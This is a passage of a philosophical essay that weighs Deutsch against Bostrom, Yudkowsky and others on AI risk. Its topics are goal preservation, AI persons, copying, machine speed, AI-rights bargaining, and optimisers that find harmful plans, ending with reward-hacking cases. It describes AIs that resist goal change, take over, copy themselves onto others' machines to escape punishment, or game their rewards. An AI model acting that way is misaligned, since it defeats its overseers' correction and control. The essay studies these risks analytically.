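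The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky believes he came up with it on a mailing list and thinks people have garbled it since. In the popular version, someone tells an AI to run a paperclip factory and it takes over the world. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to be that foolish. He worries that engineers will try to give a system a good goal, fail because this is technically difficult, and end up with a system whose goal is arbitrary, such as making tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. Pinker called the scenario "preposterous" in the conversation with Deutsch, but he was objecting to the version in which somebody programs an AI to make paperclips.

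Yudkowsky asks us to imagine that a being from another dimension offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for each paperclip. We would get very good at making paperclips, and we would still grow food and do science, because production would depend on both. He claims that a machine which wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective. The story shows that the task leaves plenty of room for intelligence, but it doesn't quite show that a mind with no other interests could do it as well, because the people in the story are still curious about many things besides paperclips.

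### Why keep a goal that you could change?

A machine that can examine its own goal may still have a reason to keep it. Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote two papers on the subject in 2008, with the idea that advanced systems will tend to develop certain common subgoals. One of these is to protect the final goal. A system is more likely to achieve its current goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent changes. Bostrom stresses that this applies only to final goals. An intelligent system will revise its subgoals all the time, as the electricity machine did.

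In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes a paperclip maximiser considering whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. To decide, it needs some measure of "better", and because it hasn't switched goals yet, that measure is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost certainly mean fewer of them, so its reflection leads it to keep its current goal.

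In some cases, a system has reason to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or drop part of a goal that takes up more memory than it is worth. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and demands that it adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser agrees and really does change its final goal, because that way there will be more paperclips.

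A different exception gives Deutsch more support. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that a system may have to restate its goal when its picture of the world changes. Many physicists in 1900 thought that light was a vibration in an invisible substance, the ether. If a machine had been given the goal of maximising vibrations in the ether and then found out that there was no ether, its instructions wouldn't have determined whether it should give up or reinterpret the goal as being about light. A creative system will overturn many of its theories, so it may have to reinterpret any goal repeatedly, and over time the goal could drift a long way. But nothing in this process steers the goal towards anything people would like.

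Deutsch thinks the idea of a final goal is mistaken. He told Harris that the paperclip story assumes morality is a hierarchy in which each idea rests on a deeper one, down to a foundation that can't change because nothing lies beneath it. He denies that knowledge can have this structure. People start with inborn desires and begin to alter them at once. Some choose celibacy, and some decide never to eat. His favourite example is parachuting, in which people turn an inborn fear of heights into a source of fun. Harris added that no man spends all his time donating to sperm banks, although that would be the best way to spread his genes.

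These examples show that creative beings can override what they were born with. But natural selection gave us many desires, and the parachutist may overcome her fear because she loves excitement or wants to impress her friends, desires that are just as human. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky agrees that making a human smarter would probably change their values, but he insists that a paperclip maximiser is not that sort of agent.

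The disagreement is over whether a goal is a claim, which can be mistaken, or a setting, which can't. Deutsch treats goals as claims. A thermostat that holds a room at 30°C isn't mistaken about the right temperature, even if the people in the room dislike it. Human goals seem to be partly claims, since we argue about them and sometimes change our minds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view requires only that some very capable systems could have goals that are settings, and the uranium argument doesn't rule that out.

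*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim that a hostile AI is possible, then talk as if they had shown that one is likely. This is a fair criticism of forecasts, but it doesn't help Deutsch, who needs the stronger claim that a creative system can't have a fixed goal.

### Two kinds of intelligence

He could still say that Bostrom has changed the subject, because skill at planning isn't the same as the ability to create explanations. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make a similar point from different assumptions in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the usual case for catastrophic risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but think "intelligence"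 means something different in each. A system that could escape our control would need *general* intelligence, like ours but greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises.

Müller and Cannon use the example of a program that plays chess or Go. Existing programs play far better than people but threaten nobody, because they model only the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise that it can't win if someone cuts its power. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame and see it as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why a program that can widen the frame this far wouldn't also consider whether winning at Go is worth so much.

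They illustrate this by listing the thoughts that an imaginary super-Go program is supposed to have and those it is supposed to lack. It can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and of killing everyone to improve its chances. It never thinks that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström agrees that there would be no such line. A superintelligent program could think about anything we can. But having a thought is different from accepting it, and more intelligence can make a thought harder to accept. A clever system can understand the sentence "the moon is made of green cheese," for instance, but will reject it because it is false. Häggström argues that "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false for the Go program if "utility" means games won and the killing doesn't affect the score,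 so a program that understood the sentence would reject it.

One of Müller and Cannon's examples supports him. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes. She may see that it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war. She is much more flexible than the soldier, but she wants to win the war throughout the example and changes only her subgoals. She might also come to doubt that the war is just, but the skills that make her a good general don't guarantee that she will.

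Müller and Cannon show that "it is only a machine, so it can't reflect" is a bad argument for expecting fixed goals. They point out that people do revise their goals on reflection, which proves that this is possible, but they don't explain why reflection must lead to revision. They add that even if their main argument succeeded, a purely instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

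### Would criticism make values converge?

Deutsch thinks reflection would improve a machine's goals because he regards morality as a form of knowledge that grows by guesswork and criticism, as science does. The standard objection is that facts alone never imply that anyone ought to do anything. He told Harris that this is true but unimportant, because "we're not after deducing. We're after explaining." Observations don't imply scientific theories either, yet we can use them to criticise theories.

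Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, in which a blogger sympathetic to Deutsch answers readers, recounts an example from Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. A bestselling book by a slave would have ruined the explanations many people gave for the doctrine that Providence intended black people to be slaves, though it would not have logically disproved the doctrine. It might also have made those people question their ideas about what a good society is.

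Values might converge in the way scientific theories do. Astronomers who start with different wrong ideas about the planets will end up with much the same theory if they keep finding and removing errors, because they are all studying the same planets. If there are moral truths, minds that start with different values and keep criticising them should also end up close together. In that case, a paperclip maximiser would discover that its goal was a mistake, as people discovered that slavery was wrong.

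Deutsch offers Harris a moral principle that anyone could reach this way. Since any of our ideas may be wrong, it is more important to protect the means of correcting them than to protect any one idea. Institutions that suppress the growth of moral knowledge are therefore immoral, and slavery is an abomination. The argument is persuasive for anyone who wants to get morality right. A paperclip maximiser would want to correct its errors about paperclips, so it would have a reason to protect its own means of correcting errors, but the argument gives it no reason to protect ours.

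For convergence to protect us, a good deal would have to be true. Häggström calls it the Moral Realism Tall Order:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is.
3. Any such agent that finds out will act on it.

Philosophers dispute all three. Yudkowsky rejects the third, saying that you can know everything about what is good "and still make paperclips". The psychologist Lance Bush, one of the Deep Dish readers, doubts the first. He asks why people who criticise moral ideas and keep the best ones should agree on which are best, when they don't agree on the best music or colour.

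Deutsch could answer that people argue about slavery, and have changed their minds about it, in a way they don't about colours. That is some evidence that morality is more than taste. But everyone in those arguments was human, and most of them could already feel pity and imagine themselves in another person's place. So we can't tell from history whether they were converging on a truth that any mind would recognise or working out what their shared feelings implied. To distinguish the two, we would need evidence from a mind without those feelings.

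Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, but he admits that an earlier argument of his own is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't outgrow the goal of making paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never really been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This reply assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

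Even if values did converge, people might not like the result. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would not be an efficient use of that matter. Deutsch himself told Harris he could imagine situations in which it would be right for the human race to commit suicide. The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a middle position to Häggström, in which reflection might lead minds to one of several stable sets of values, depending on where they start. In that case, the values that engineers first gave a machine would matter a great deal, even though it might not keep them.

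In a related argument against the orthogonality thesis, the Deep Dish author claimed that an intelligent being's goals must be explicable, since anything that creates explanations can explain itself to us. A reader, Ali Afroz, pointed out that a paperclip maximiser could do this too. It could explain that it acts as it does to make more paperclips, and that it wants paperclips because of how it was programmed. The author accepted this and gave up that part of his case. He agreed that an explicable goal need not be benign, since serial killers and ruthless dictators are also universal explainers.

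He still believes that an artificial person would reprogram any instinct that conflicted with its best moral explanations, as people do. But people don't always do this. Many smokers can explain exactly why they should quit, yet they keep smoking. His claim holds only if the moral explanation has more power over the system than the instinct does, which is the third of Häggström's conditions.

### Creativity in one channel

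Deutsch admitted to Harris that no deep principle prevents people from building a machine with a monstrous aim, so he needs a second argument. In the 2019 essay, he argues that forcing someone's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. So a fixated mind may be possible, but it will be at a disadvantage against people who are free to think.

He takes his evidence from the static cultures of prehistory, where people used their creativity almost entirely to copy their elders. He told Harris that tools changed so slowly that geologists can't tell apart artefacts made within 10,000 years of each other. In the essay he says that when creativity went wrong in our ancestors, it produced stasis rather than turning the planet into paper clips, because they could no longer solve unexpected problems.

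Yet these people became the top predator, so even badly impaired creativity can be enough against weaker rivals. He can reply that a fixated machine would be competing with modern people, who innovate, and not with lions. This is a good reply, but it makes the outcome depend on how large the impairment is. If fixation halved a machine's inventiveness but the machine thought a thousand times faster than we do, we couldn't count on beating it.

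The analogy also has a deeper flaw, which is that static societies, as Deutsch describes them, punished new methods. Even someone who found a better way to light a fire had broken with tradition. A paperclip maximiser has a fixed goal, but it gains from every improvement in its methods, so it has good reason to look for new ideas rather than suppress them. The long stasis of those societies is evidence of what happens when a culture forbids innovation, but it is weak evidence about a mind that constantly innovates to serve one goal.

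Deutsch's own wartime example is a closer comparison. The Allies' aim of winning the war stayed fixed for years while they drew on pure mathematics and crossword puzzles to achieve it. The comparison is imperfect because the people who solved the puzzles had taken them up for pleasure before anyone needed them. Deutsch similarly observes that an artificial person could bring ideas to chess from its other interests. A mind that had only ever cared about one thing might have fewer ideas to bring.

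A creative system with a fixed goal could pick up other interests as subgoals, as Deutsch's relatives did with the languages they needed after migrating. It's an open question whether it would explore as widely as someone who explores for fun. The most plausible form of Deutsch's claim may be that single-mindedness is a handicap. But he hasn't shown that the handicap would be large enough to make a fixated mind safe, and he doesn't write as if he thinks it would be. In the same passage of the essay, he lists mentally warped AGIs, along with mentally warped teenagers, among the weapons that enemies of civilisation might use.

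## Would an artificial person be as safe as a human one?

Deutsch's claim that every creative AI is a person, even if true, is reassuring only if people seldom become dangerous and the artificial ones who do are no harder to stop than human criminals. Deutsch argues that both conditions hold, but nearly all his evidence comes from humans, who grow up slowly, think at roughly the same speed as one another and cannot copy themselves.

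### One child in 100 million

In his 2019 essay, Deutsch writes that members of an open society, human or artificial, "do not have an inherent tendency to violence". He explained why in the conversation with Pinker that Walker hosted. Every society has to fit creative people into a stable order, and for most of history societies did this by crushing their creativity. The Enlightenment found a better way in what Popper called traditions of criticism, which are stable customs that let people challenge established ideas. Sceptics had seemingly unanswerable arguments that this would fail, such as that if everyone could vote, 51% of the people would tax the other 49% into starvation. Nothing like that happened, and Deutsch expects the same traditions to work for artificial persons.

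Deutsch told Pinker that no more than about one child in 100 million becomes a serious threat to everyone else. He thinks we can do better with AGIs, because their makers will have a stake in society's survival and will know they are doing something new. But he says the makers must let an AGI join society as a person, because he knows of no other way to keep it from becoming immoral. He says creating one without giving it that chance would be a crime against humanity as well as against the AGI.

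The figure is a guess, and it implies that only about 80 of the world's eight billion people are seriously dangerous. Far more people than that commit murder, so Deutsch must mean people who could harm society as a whole. Their number depends on what people can do as well as what they want. Ali Afroz, a reader whom Deep Dish answers, says nobody needs to worry about him under normal conditions, but he would worry about a random human who acquired superhuman powers. If artificial persons are more capable than we are, the same proportion of bad characters could do much more harm.

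The figure also leaves out what people do together. In Strange Loop's *AGI, the origins of quantum computing, and the future of humanity* (2025), a podcast interview, Deutsch said every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by impeding its own ability to solve problems. If so, societies of people have a terrible record, even though very few of their members were monsters. Artificial persons might make the same mistake. Deutsch admits in the essay that if engineers evolved AGIs in a virtual world, nobody would know how to prevent the AGIs from developing a static culture.

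### Minds without a human childhood

Afroz trusts ordinary people partly because of their "genetic programming". Babies become attached to whoever looks after them, and small children are often upset by another child's crying before anyone has explained why they should care. Children also spend years too weak to do much damage, which gives adults time to correct them. An artificial person would have none of this unless its makers built it in, and they might not know how.

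Deutsch could reply that biology can't be what makes people decent. The essay notes that crowds once applauded while the authorities burned infidels, and human genes have hardly changed since then, so culture must account for most of the improvement. That is strong evidence that biology isn't enough, but it doesn't show that culture would be enough without it, because every child who has learned to be decent also had human biology. Moral argument might make up for an artificial person's lack of that biology if it brought very different minds to the same values, but nobody has shown that it would.

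### The slave revolt

Deutsch thinks the most likely AGI disaster is one we would cause by enslaving AGIs. He told Pinker that AGIs will have rights, that making them perform huge computations for us would be slavery, and that "the only possible outcome I see for that is a slave revolt." He had already discussed such a revolt in Conversations with Tyler (2021), and in the essay he says the slaves would be morally entitled to rebel. He proposes giving AGIs full rights and cultural membership to prevent this, and he guesses that we will have the sense to do so. Pinker doubts that a machine would mind being a slave, and would rather we built AIs "as tools rather than as agents or rivals".

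If Deutsch is right about the revolt, the estimate of one in 100 million applies only to persons whom society treats well. A large share of a mistreated population might turn hostile at the same time, and with good reason. So safety would depend on the makers recognising the first artificial persons as persons.

Deutsch also expects that we will know an AGI when we see one. He told Strange Loop that the first sign of AGI will be a theory of what makes a program an AGI, rather than anything in a machine, and that programmers will then write one. In that case the makers will know what they have made. But evolution produced people without any theory, and engineers might do the same by accident. A company might then sincerely believe it had a tool, run it day and night, and delete it when a better version was ready. Slave owners saw people every day and still denied that they had rights, and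 like the company, they had a lot of money at stake.

### Can a court punish software?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different problem in an essay for the same collection, which Deutsch quotes. He asks what penalty a robot would face for breaking a promise. Locking it in a cell or dismantling it would be little punishment, because software is easy to record and transmit, which makes the robot effectively immortal. Dennett says robots are like Superman, too invulnerable to make a credible promise.

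Deutsch has other answers besides the fines he thinks courts could impose. He argues that a running copy needs hardware, so an AGI that copies itself has to share its possessions with the copy. He compares an AGI that makes a backup to escape the consequences of its crimes to a gangster boss who sends minions to commit crimes and take the blame, which the law already has ways of dealing with. He told Strange Loop that an AGI will own the computer it runs on. To copy itself onto someone else's machine, it would need the owner's permission, and the owner would have to give up the machine permanently, like someone donating a kidney.

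Fines are a good answer to Dennett, since anything with plans needs resources and therefore has something to lose. The answer about copying is weaker. A running copy is expensive, but a stored one needs only some disk space, and an AGI willing to break into other people's computers could put copies there without permission. An AGI with a hidden copy abroad might not be very afraid of being dismantled. The gangster comparison also leaves out that prosecutors sometimes catch gangsters by offering a minion a lighter sentence for testifying against the boss. Two copies with the same aims might have no reason to betray each other.

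Deutsch relies more on character than on punishment. He says society couldn't work if people kept their promises mainly out of fear. That is probably true, but courts exist for the people whose character fails. If courts work less well on software than on humans, an artificial person's upbringing has to be more reliable than a human's.

### A million copies of one mind

Joel Hellermark, a host of Strange Loop, asked Deutsch whether a billion minds of his own calibre would be a massive advantage for humanity. Deutsch said that two might be an advantage. He appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that people gain from trade by specialising in the work for which they give up the least. He took this to imply that people are valuable because they differ, so a billion clones would all compete for the same dream job. His other host, Gustav Söderström, suggested that two Deutsches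 working in parallel would still achieve more than one. Deutsch answered that a second lifetime after the first would help, but that parallel copies would both do the same thing.

Two identical surgeons in two hospitals can operate on twice as many patients as one. Comparative advantage explains why differences make trade worthwhile, but it doesn't follow that identical workers are useless. A company with one excellent artificial engineer would have good reason to run thousands of copies, and an artificial person with a cause might want thousands of copies of itself.

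Copying changes the risk even if Deutsch's estimate of one dangerous mind in 100 million is exactly right. Among a million independent minds, the expected number of dangerous ones is 0.01. The expected number is the same for a million copies of one mind, but either all of them would be dangerous or none would.

| | A million independent minds | A million copies of one mind |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of dangerous minds | 0.01 | 0.01 |
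| Chance that any are dangerous | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Number of dangerous minds in that case | Almost certainly 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Decent minds among the rest | 999,999 | 0 |

At these odds copying makes trouble a million times less likely, but if the copied mind is dangerous, every copy would be too. Suppose the true rate for a new kind of mind is 1 in 1,000. A million independent minds would then include about 1,000 dangerous ones and 999,000 others who could help stop them. A million copies of one mind would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being dangerous, with no decent ones to stop them. Human societies cope with their criminals largely because most people don't side with them.

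In practice, copies would become less alike as they had different experiences, so the risk would be somewhere between the two columns. But they would all start with any flaw in the original, such as a tendency to be persuaded by a particular bad argument.

### A killer who thinks at machine speed

Deep Dish asks what we would do with a serial killer who thinks at light speed. A reader called Jacob points out that human killers think slowly and that we can imprison or kill them. If a machine thought 1,000 times faster than a person and the police took a day to respond, the machine would have the equivalent of nearly three years to plan its next move.

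The Deep Dish author raised the question on the Increments podcast, whose hosts, Vaden and Ben Chugg, both reject the usual case for AI doom. Vaden argued that a human with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon. He said the invention of the computer was a much bigger leap than going from a person with a supercomputer to an AGI would be. He also argued that fast thinking can't replace experiments. For example, nobody knows for certain why we sleep. An AGI could quickly run through theories, but to test them it would have to recruit participants, build equipment and wait for ships to deliver the materials.

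Chugg agreed that experiments would always take the most time, but he denied that a human with a computer matches an AGI. He argued that a computer speeds up only the thinking people hand over to it, and that they still do most of their creative thinking "at the speed of meat". He asked Vaden to imagine a second Earth where everyone had a fast silicon brain, and to consider whether the two worlds would rapidly diverge. Vaden agreed that speed would matter there, but still thought the big leap had already happened.

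Chugg's argument is stronger. In Deutsch's terms, a computer that could take over the creative part of someone's thinking would itself be a person. So a human with a computer would match an AGI only if the computer were running an AGI. Deutsch's hope that people will think with the same fast hardware depends on somebody inventing a way to connect them to it in time.

Vaden's point about experiments is stronger, and Deutsch makes it too. He told Strange Loop that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will get ten times as much thinking done, but an astronomer waiting for data from a satellite will wait three years no matter how fast her hardware is. He told Pinker that runaway self-improvement is one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario, because an AI could improve its hardware only by doing experiments.

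How much a faster mind helps depends on the task. Suppose a project takes three years of thought and three years of collecting data. A mind that is 1,000 times faster does the thinking in about a day, but the project still takes three years instead of six. If the project takes three years of thought and one day of testing, the fast mind finishes in about two days. Designing a new disease is closer to the first case. Breaking into a bank's computers is closer to the second, because a computer can test many attacks in seconds. An AGI improving its own program, rather than its hardware, might not have to wait long either.

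Deep Dish sided with Chugg and added an argument based on Popper. If knowledge grows by guessing and criticism, an AGI with every book ever written could do a lot of useful thinking before it needed an experiment. The writer had turned to critics of AI doom for reassurance but ended up slightly more worried.

### Reasoning with something that isn't a person

Premise 3 is comforting mainly because it implies that we can reason with an artificial person. But someone can understand an argument and still not be persuaded by it, as many dictators have shown. Persuasion also takes time, and a fast attacker might not give us enough.

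We may also be able to reason with something that isn't a person. We can try to convince someone that his aims are wrong, or we can offer him something that serves the aims he already has. Perhaps only a person can respond to the first approach, but a system can respond to the second if it has goals, predicts what others will do and chooses accordingly. A paperclip maximiser could reject every moral argument and still accept steel in return for leaving a town alone.

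In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base a proposal on this kind of bargaining. They argue that the law should let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. The proposal covers systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whether or not they are conscious or count as persons.

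Salib and Goldstein consider an AI whose goals conflict with ours, that can plan strategically, and that might win a fight with humanity but couldn't be sure of winning. Under present law, the AI is a company's property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can foresee this and has reason to strike first, and humans can foresee that. The table shows their illustrative payoffs, with the AIs' payoff first in each pair.

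| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or stays peaceful (5,000 instead of 3,000). So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

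Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs a right not to be deleted, the least Deutsch's remedy would include, is too fragile by itself to solve the problem. Humans would still make the AIs work for them, but would have to treat them better. That might give obedient AIs 1,500, more than they would get from war, and leave humans with 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no concession would be both large enough to keep the AIs obedient and small enough for humans to be worth making. Any gain for the AIs would also be a loss for humans, so the AIs would expect humans to take the right back eventually.

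Trade is different because both sides gain. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the 5,000 gained from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace, including a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. This evidence is encouraging, but the traders were all human, so it has the same limitation as Deutsch's evidence about children.

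### What could go wrong with the bargain?

The figure of 1,667 exchanges is based on the assumption that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the traders are patient enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.0006. With one exchange a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. An AI that discounted the future more steeply, perhaps because it expected its makers to replace it soon, would do better to attack.

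The two sides would also have to trust each other, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If peaceful trade were worth 6,000 to the AIs, they would do better to trade only if they thought the chance of a human attack was below 50%. If it were worth 5,100, the chance would have to be below about 9%.

Salib and Goldstein admit that the plan fails if humans have nothing left to sell. They hope that comparative advantage will keep us useful even after AIs surpass us at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. An AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, so that its chips could keep looking for primes. But if it were short of energy instead of chips, people would be using up what it needed most, and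 it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." Comparative advantage can make trading with us more profitable than ignoring us without making it more profitable than conquering us, and a system that was certain to win might not need to bargain.

Salib and Goldstein would grant far fewer rights than Deutsch. They would deny AIs the rights to copy and improve themselves, and any comprehensive right to privacy, because these could upset the balance of power or hide a shift in it. They treat copies that share goals and can coordinate as a single actor, so a million of them with property rights might amount to one very rich owner. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI inalienable ownership of the computing power it needs and of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It leaves open how to tell one digital agent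 from another when they can multiply. Until somebody settles that, a court won't know whom to fine when one copy breaks a contract that another copy signed.

Some experts also worry that rights for AIs would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict, and that the law could settle conflicts between people and AIs in the same way, by balancing rights and following due process. This works for human suspects partly because the police can hold them until the hearing. A machine that thought 1,000 times faster than the judge could do a lot during a week-long hearing, so somebody would need the power to stop it first and hold the hearing afterwards. Stopping a machine before its hearing would be less unfair than detaining a person, because if the court ruled for the machine, its owner or a friend could restart it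 exactly as it was.

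## Can a program that understands nothing be more dangerous than an ordinary tool?

The dichotomy's second premise is that a system without creativity is a tool, and people can cope with it as they cope with other tools. A possible counterexample is a powerful optimiser, a process that searches among possibilities for those that score high on some criterion. It doesn't need an explanation of why its choices work to find ones that nobody expected, and some of these may do harm.

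In the conversation that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky asked Harris to picture every possible outcome ranked from least to most preferred. Optimisation makes outcomes near the top of that ranking more likely. He added that the best Go players can't predict where AlphaGo, a program that beat the human champion, will play, because if they could, they would be as good as it is. But anyone who knows what the program is for can predict that it will win. The user of a strong optimiser may therefore foresee the result but not how it will come about, while someone swinging a hammer can foresee both.

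### How a chess program searches

Deutsch describes how a chess program searches in his 2019 essay. Each position has a finite tree of possible continuations, and the program has to find a branch that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. If every position allowed 30 moves, ten moves by each player would produce 30^20, or about 3.5 × 10^29, continuations. No computer could examine them all, so better engines search only promising branches.

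A person playing chess can decide halfway through to go for the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. A chess program can't consider such ideas, and Deutsch argues that this disability is "the very means by which it plays chess". He likes the acronym TOM (Totally Obedient Moron) as a description of every program so far.

A program can have a narrow aim and still use a wide range of methods. A chess engine doesn't get bored and start playing for beauty, but it rejects a line of play only if it scores badly. If giving up the queen leads to checkmate six moves later, a good engine will do it, however strange the move looks to a human player. This does no harm in chess, where every legal move is acceptable, but outside chess people rule out many actions without ever writing them down.

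### A trillion dollars from a blank network

Patel asked Deutsch about a hypothetical program, trained on financial history and told to make him a trillion dollars on the stock market, that wouldn't be an artificial person but would be very powerful. Deutsch compared it to the paperclip, whose inventor could have made a fortune. The value would have come from the inventor's idea, not from the paperclips. Likewise, he said, if someone built "a dumb arbitrage machine" that profited from price differences too complicated for other traders to notice, the money would have come from the builder's idea of how to search for them.

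Patel replied that newer programs differ from the chess engines of the 1990s, which relied on knowledge that experts had put in. He was thinking of DeepMind's AlphaZero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started with random moves and was given no knowledge of chess except the rules. It played against itself, and a neural network learned from the results which moves to consider and how good each position was. These estimates guided the search in later games, which gave the network better games to learn from. Within 24 hours AlphaZero was playing chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level, and it beat a world-champion program in each.

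*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games in nine hours, or more than 1,300 a second, to beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Yudkowsky told Harris that people argued afterwards about whether Stockfish had been at its best. He preferred the physicist Max Tegmark's remark that the real story was AlphaZero's victory over the human programmers, who had spent years building special-purpose code for chess and Go.

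The risk a program poses does not depend on who deserves credit for its results. Deutsch could say that the valuable idea was still human, because people invented the training method. They did, but nobody at DeepMind supplied the chess strategy. Giving AlphaZero's designers all the credit would mean crediting them with moves they could neither have found nor predicted. Perhaps they deserve it, but a trillion dollars buys the same things and a harmful trade ruins the same people either way.

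Deutsch's other answer to Patel is better. He said, "I think it's possible in chess, but not in the economy", because most economic value comes from new knowledge. He thinks no program short of an artificial person could have had the idea that a smartphone would be good to have, when most people thought it wouldn't work. Chess is also easier to simulate. AlphaZero could play 44 million games because the rules of chess provide a perfect simulation and an exact score. Nobody has a simulation of the economy good enough to practise on, and there is only one financial history to learn from.

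What AlphaZero learned from one board game doesn't carry over even to another board game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design learned chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. Deep Dish calls AlphaZero a poster child for this kind of training because it had "crystal-clear win conditions", which almost nothing in real life has. Deep Dish therefore expects many finely tuned tools that work extremely well in their own domains, but no general intelligence.

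This is good evidence that a blank network won't invent the next smartphone from old share prices, but weaker evidence that it is safe. Deutsch allows that arbitrage can take a lot of money out of the economy without creating anything. Doing harm may take even less originality, since a program that takes or breaks things doesn't have to come up with anything people would want to buy. Some harmful tasks are also fairly similar to chess, in that success is easy to check. A program that guesses passwords, for example, gets immediate feedback on each guess.

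### The best of 10,000 plans

A toy example shows how search can produce harm without any motive. Suppose a program generates plans to cut a factory's costs and scores each one by the money it would save. The scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One plan in 100 involves dumping waste in a river, which saves money and so adds 2 to the plan's score. The owners have forbidden dumping, but they haven't given the program that rule.

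If the owners pick one plan at random, there is a 1% chance that it involves dumping. Now suppose they pick the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans. About 9,900 are clean, and the best of these typically scores about 3.9. About 100 involve dumping, and the best of these would score about 2.5 without the extra 2 points. With them, it scores about 4.5, so the owners usually pick a plan that involves dumping.

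| Number of plans compared | Chance that the best one involves dumping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

The planner neither wants to pollute nor understands what a river is. The only change from one row to the next is that it compares more plans.

Ordinary tools fail differently. If one drill in 100 has a faulty switch, about 1% of buyers will get a bad drill, and a more careful manufacturer can reduce the figure. With the planner, a more powerful search makes the bad outcome more likely. Testing can also be misleading. An inspector who read 100 of the plans at random would probably find one or two that involved dumping, or none, and might conclude that the planner was about 99% safe.

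Suppose the owners add a filter that removes 99 of every 100 dumping plans before the planner chooses. Among 10,000 plans, about one dumping plan will get through, and the chance that the chosen plan involves dumping falls from 90% to about 4%. That is still four times the risk of picking a plan at random with no filter. With the same filter and a million plans, the risk is about 22%. These figures assume that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the scores. If the plans that save the most money also tend to hide the dumping best, the risk will be higher.

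The arithmetic depends on the extra 2 points. If dumping cost money instead of saving it, a more powerful search would make dumping rarer. So Deutsch could reply that people can find out about the problem and change the criterion. If the owners subtracted 3 points for dumping, the planner would hardly ever choose it. The owners can do this for any harmful route they have thought of, but a search is most useful when it finds routes nobody has thought of, and they can't subtract points for those in advance.

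### Buckets, bricks and keys

Engineers have seen this happen in real systems. They call it specification gaming when a system does well on the criterion its makers wrote down, but in a way they didn't intend. When the criterion is the reward used to train the system, engineers often call it reward hacking.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts several cases from the research literature. In one from 2017, designers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another, from 2020, a system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the red brick's height when the system let go. It learned to turn the red brick on its end. Omohundro, whom Bostrom credits with the idea of common subgoals, had described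 a similar fault earlier in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagined a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number directly without playing chess.

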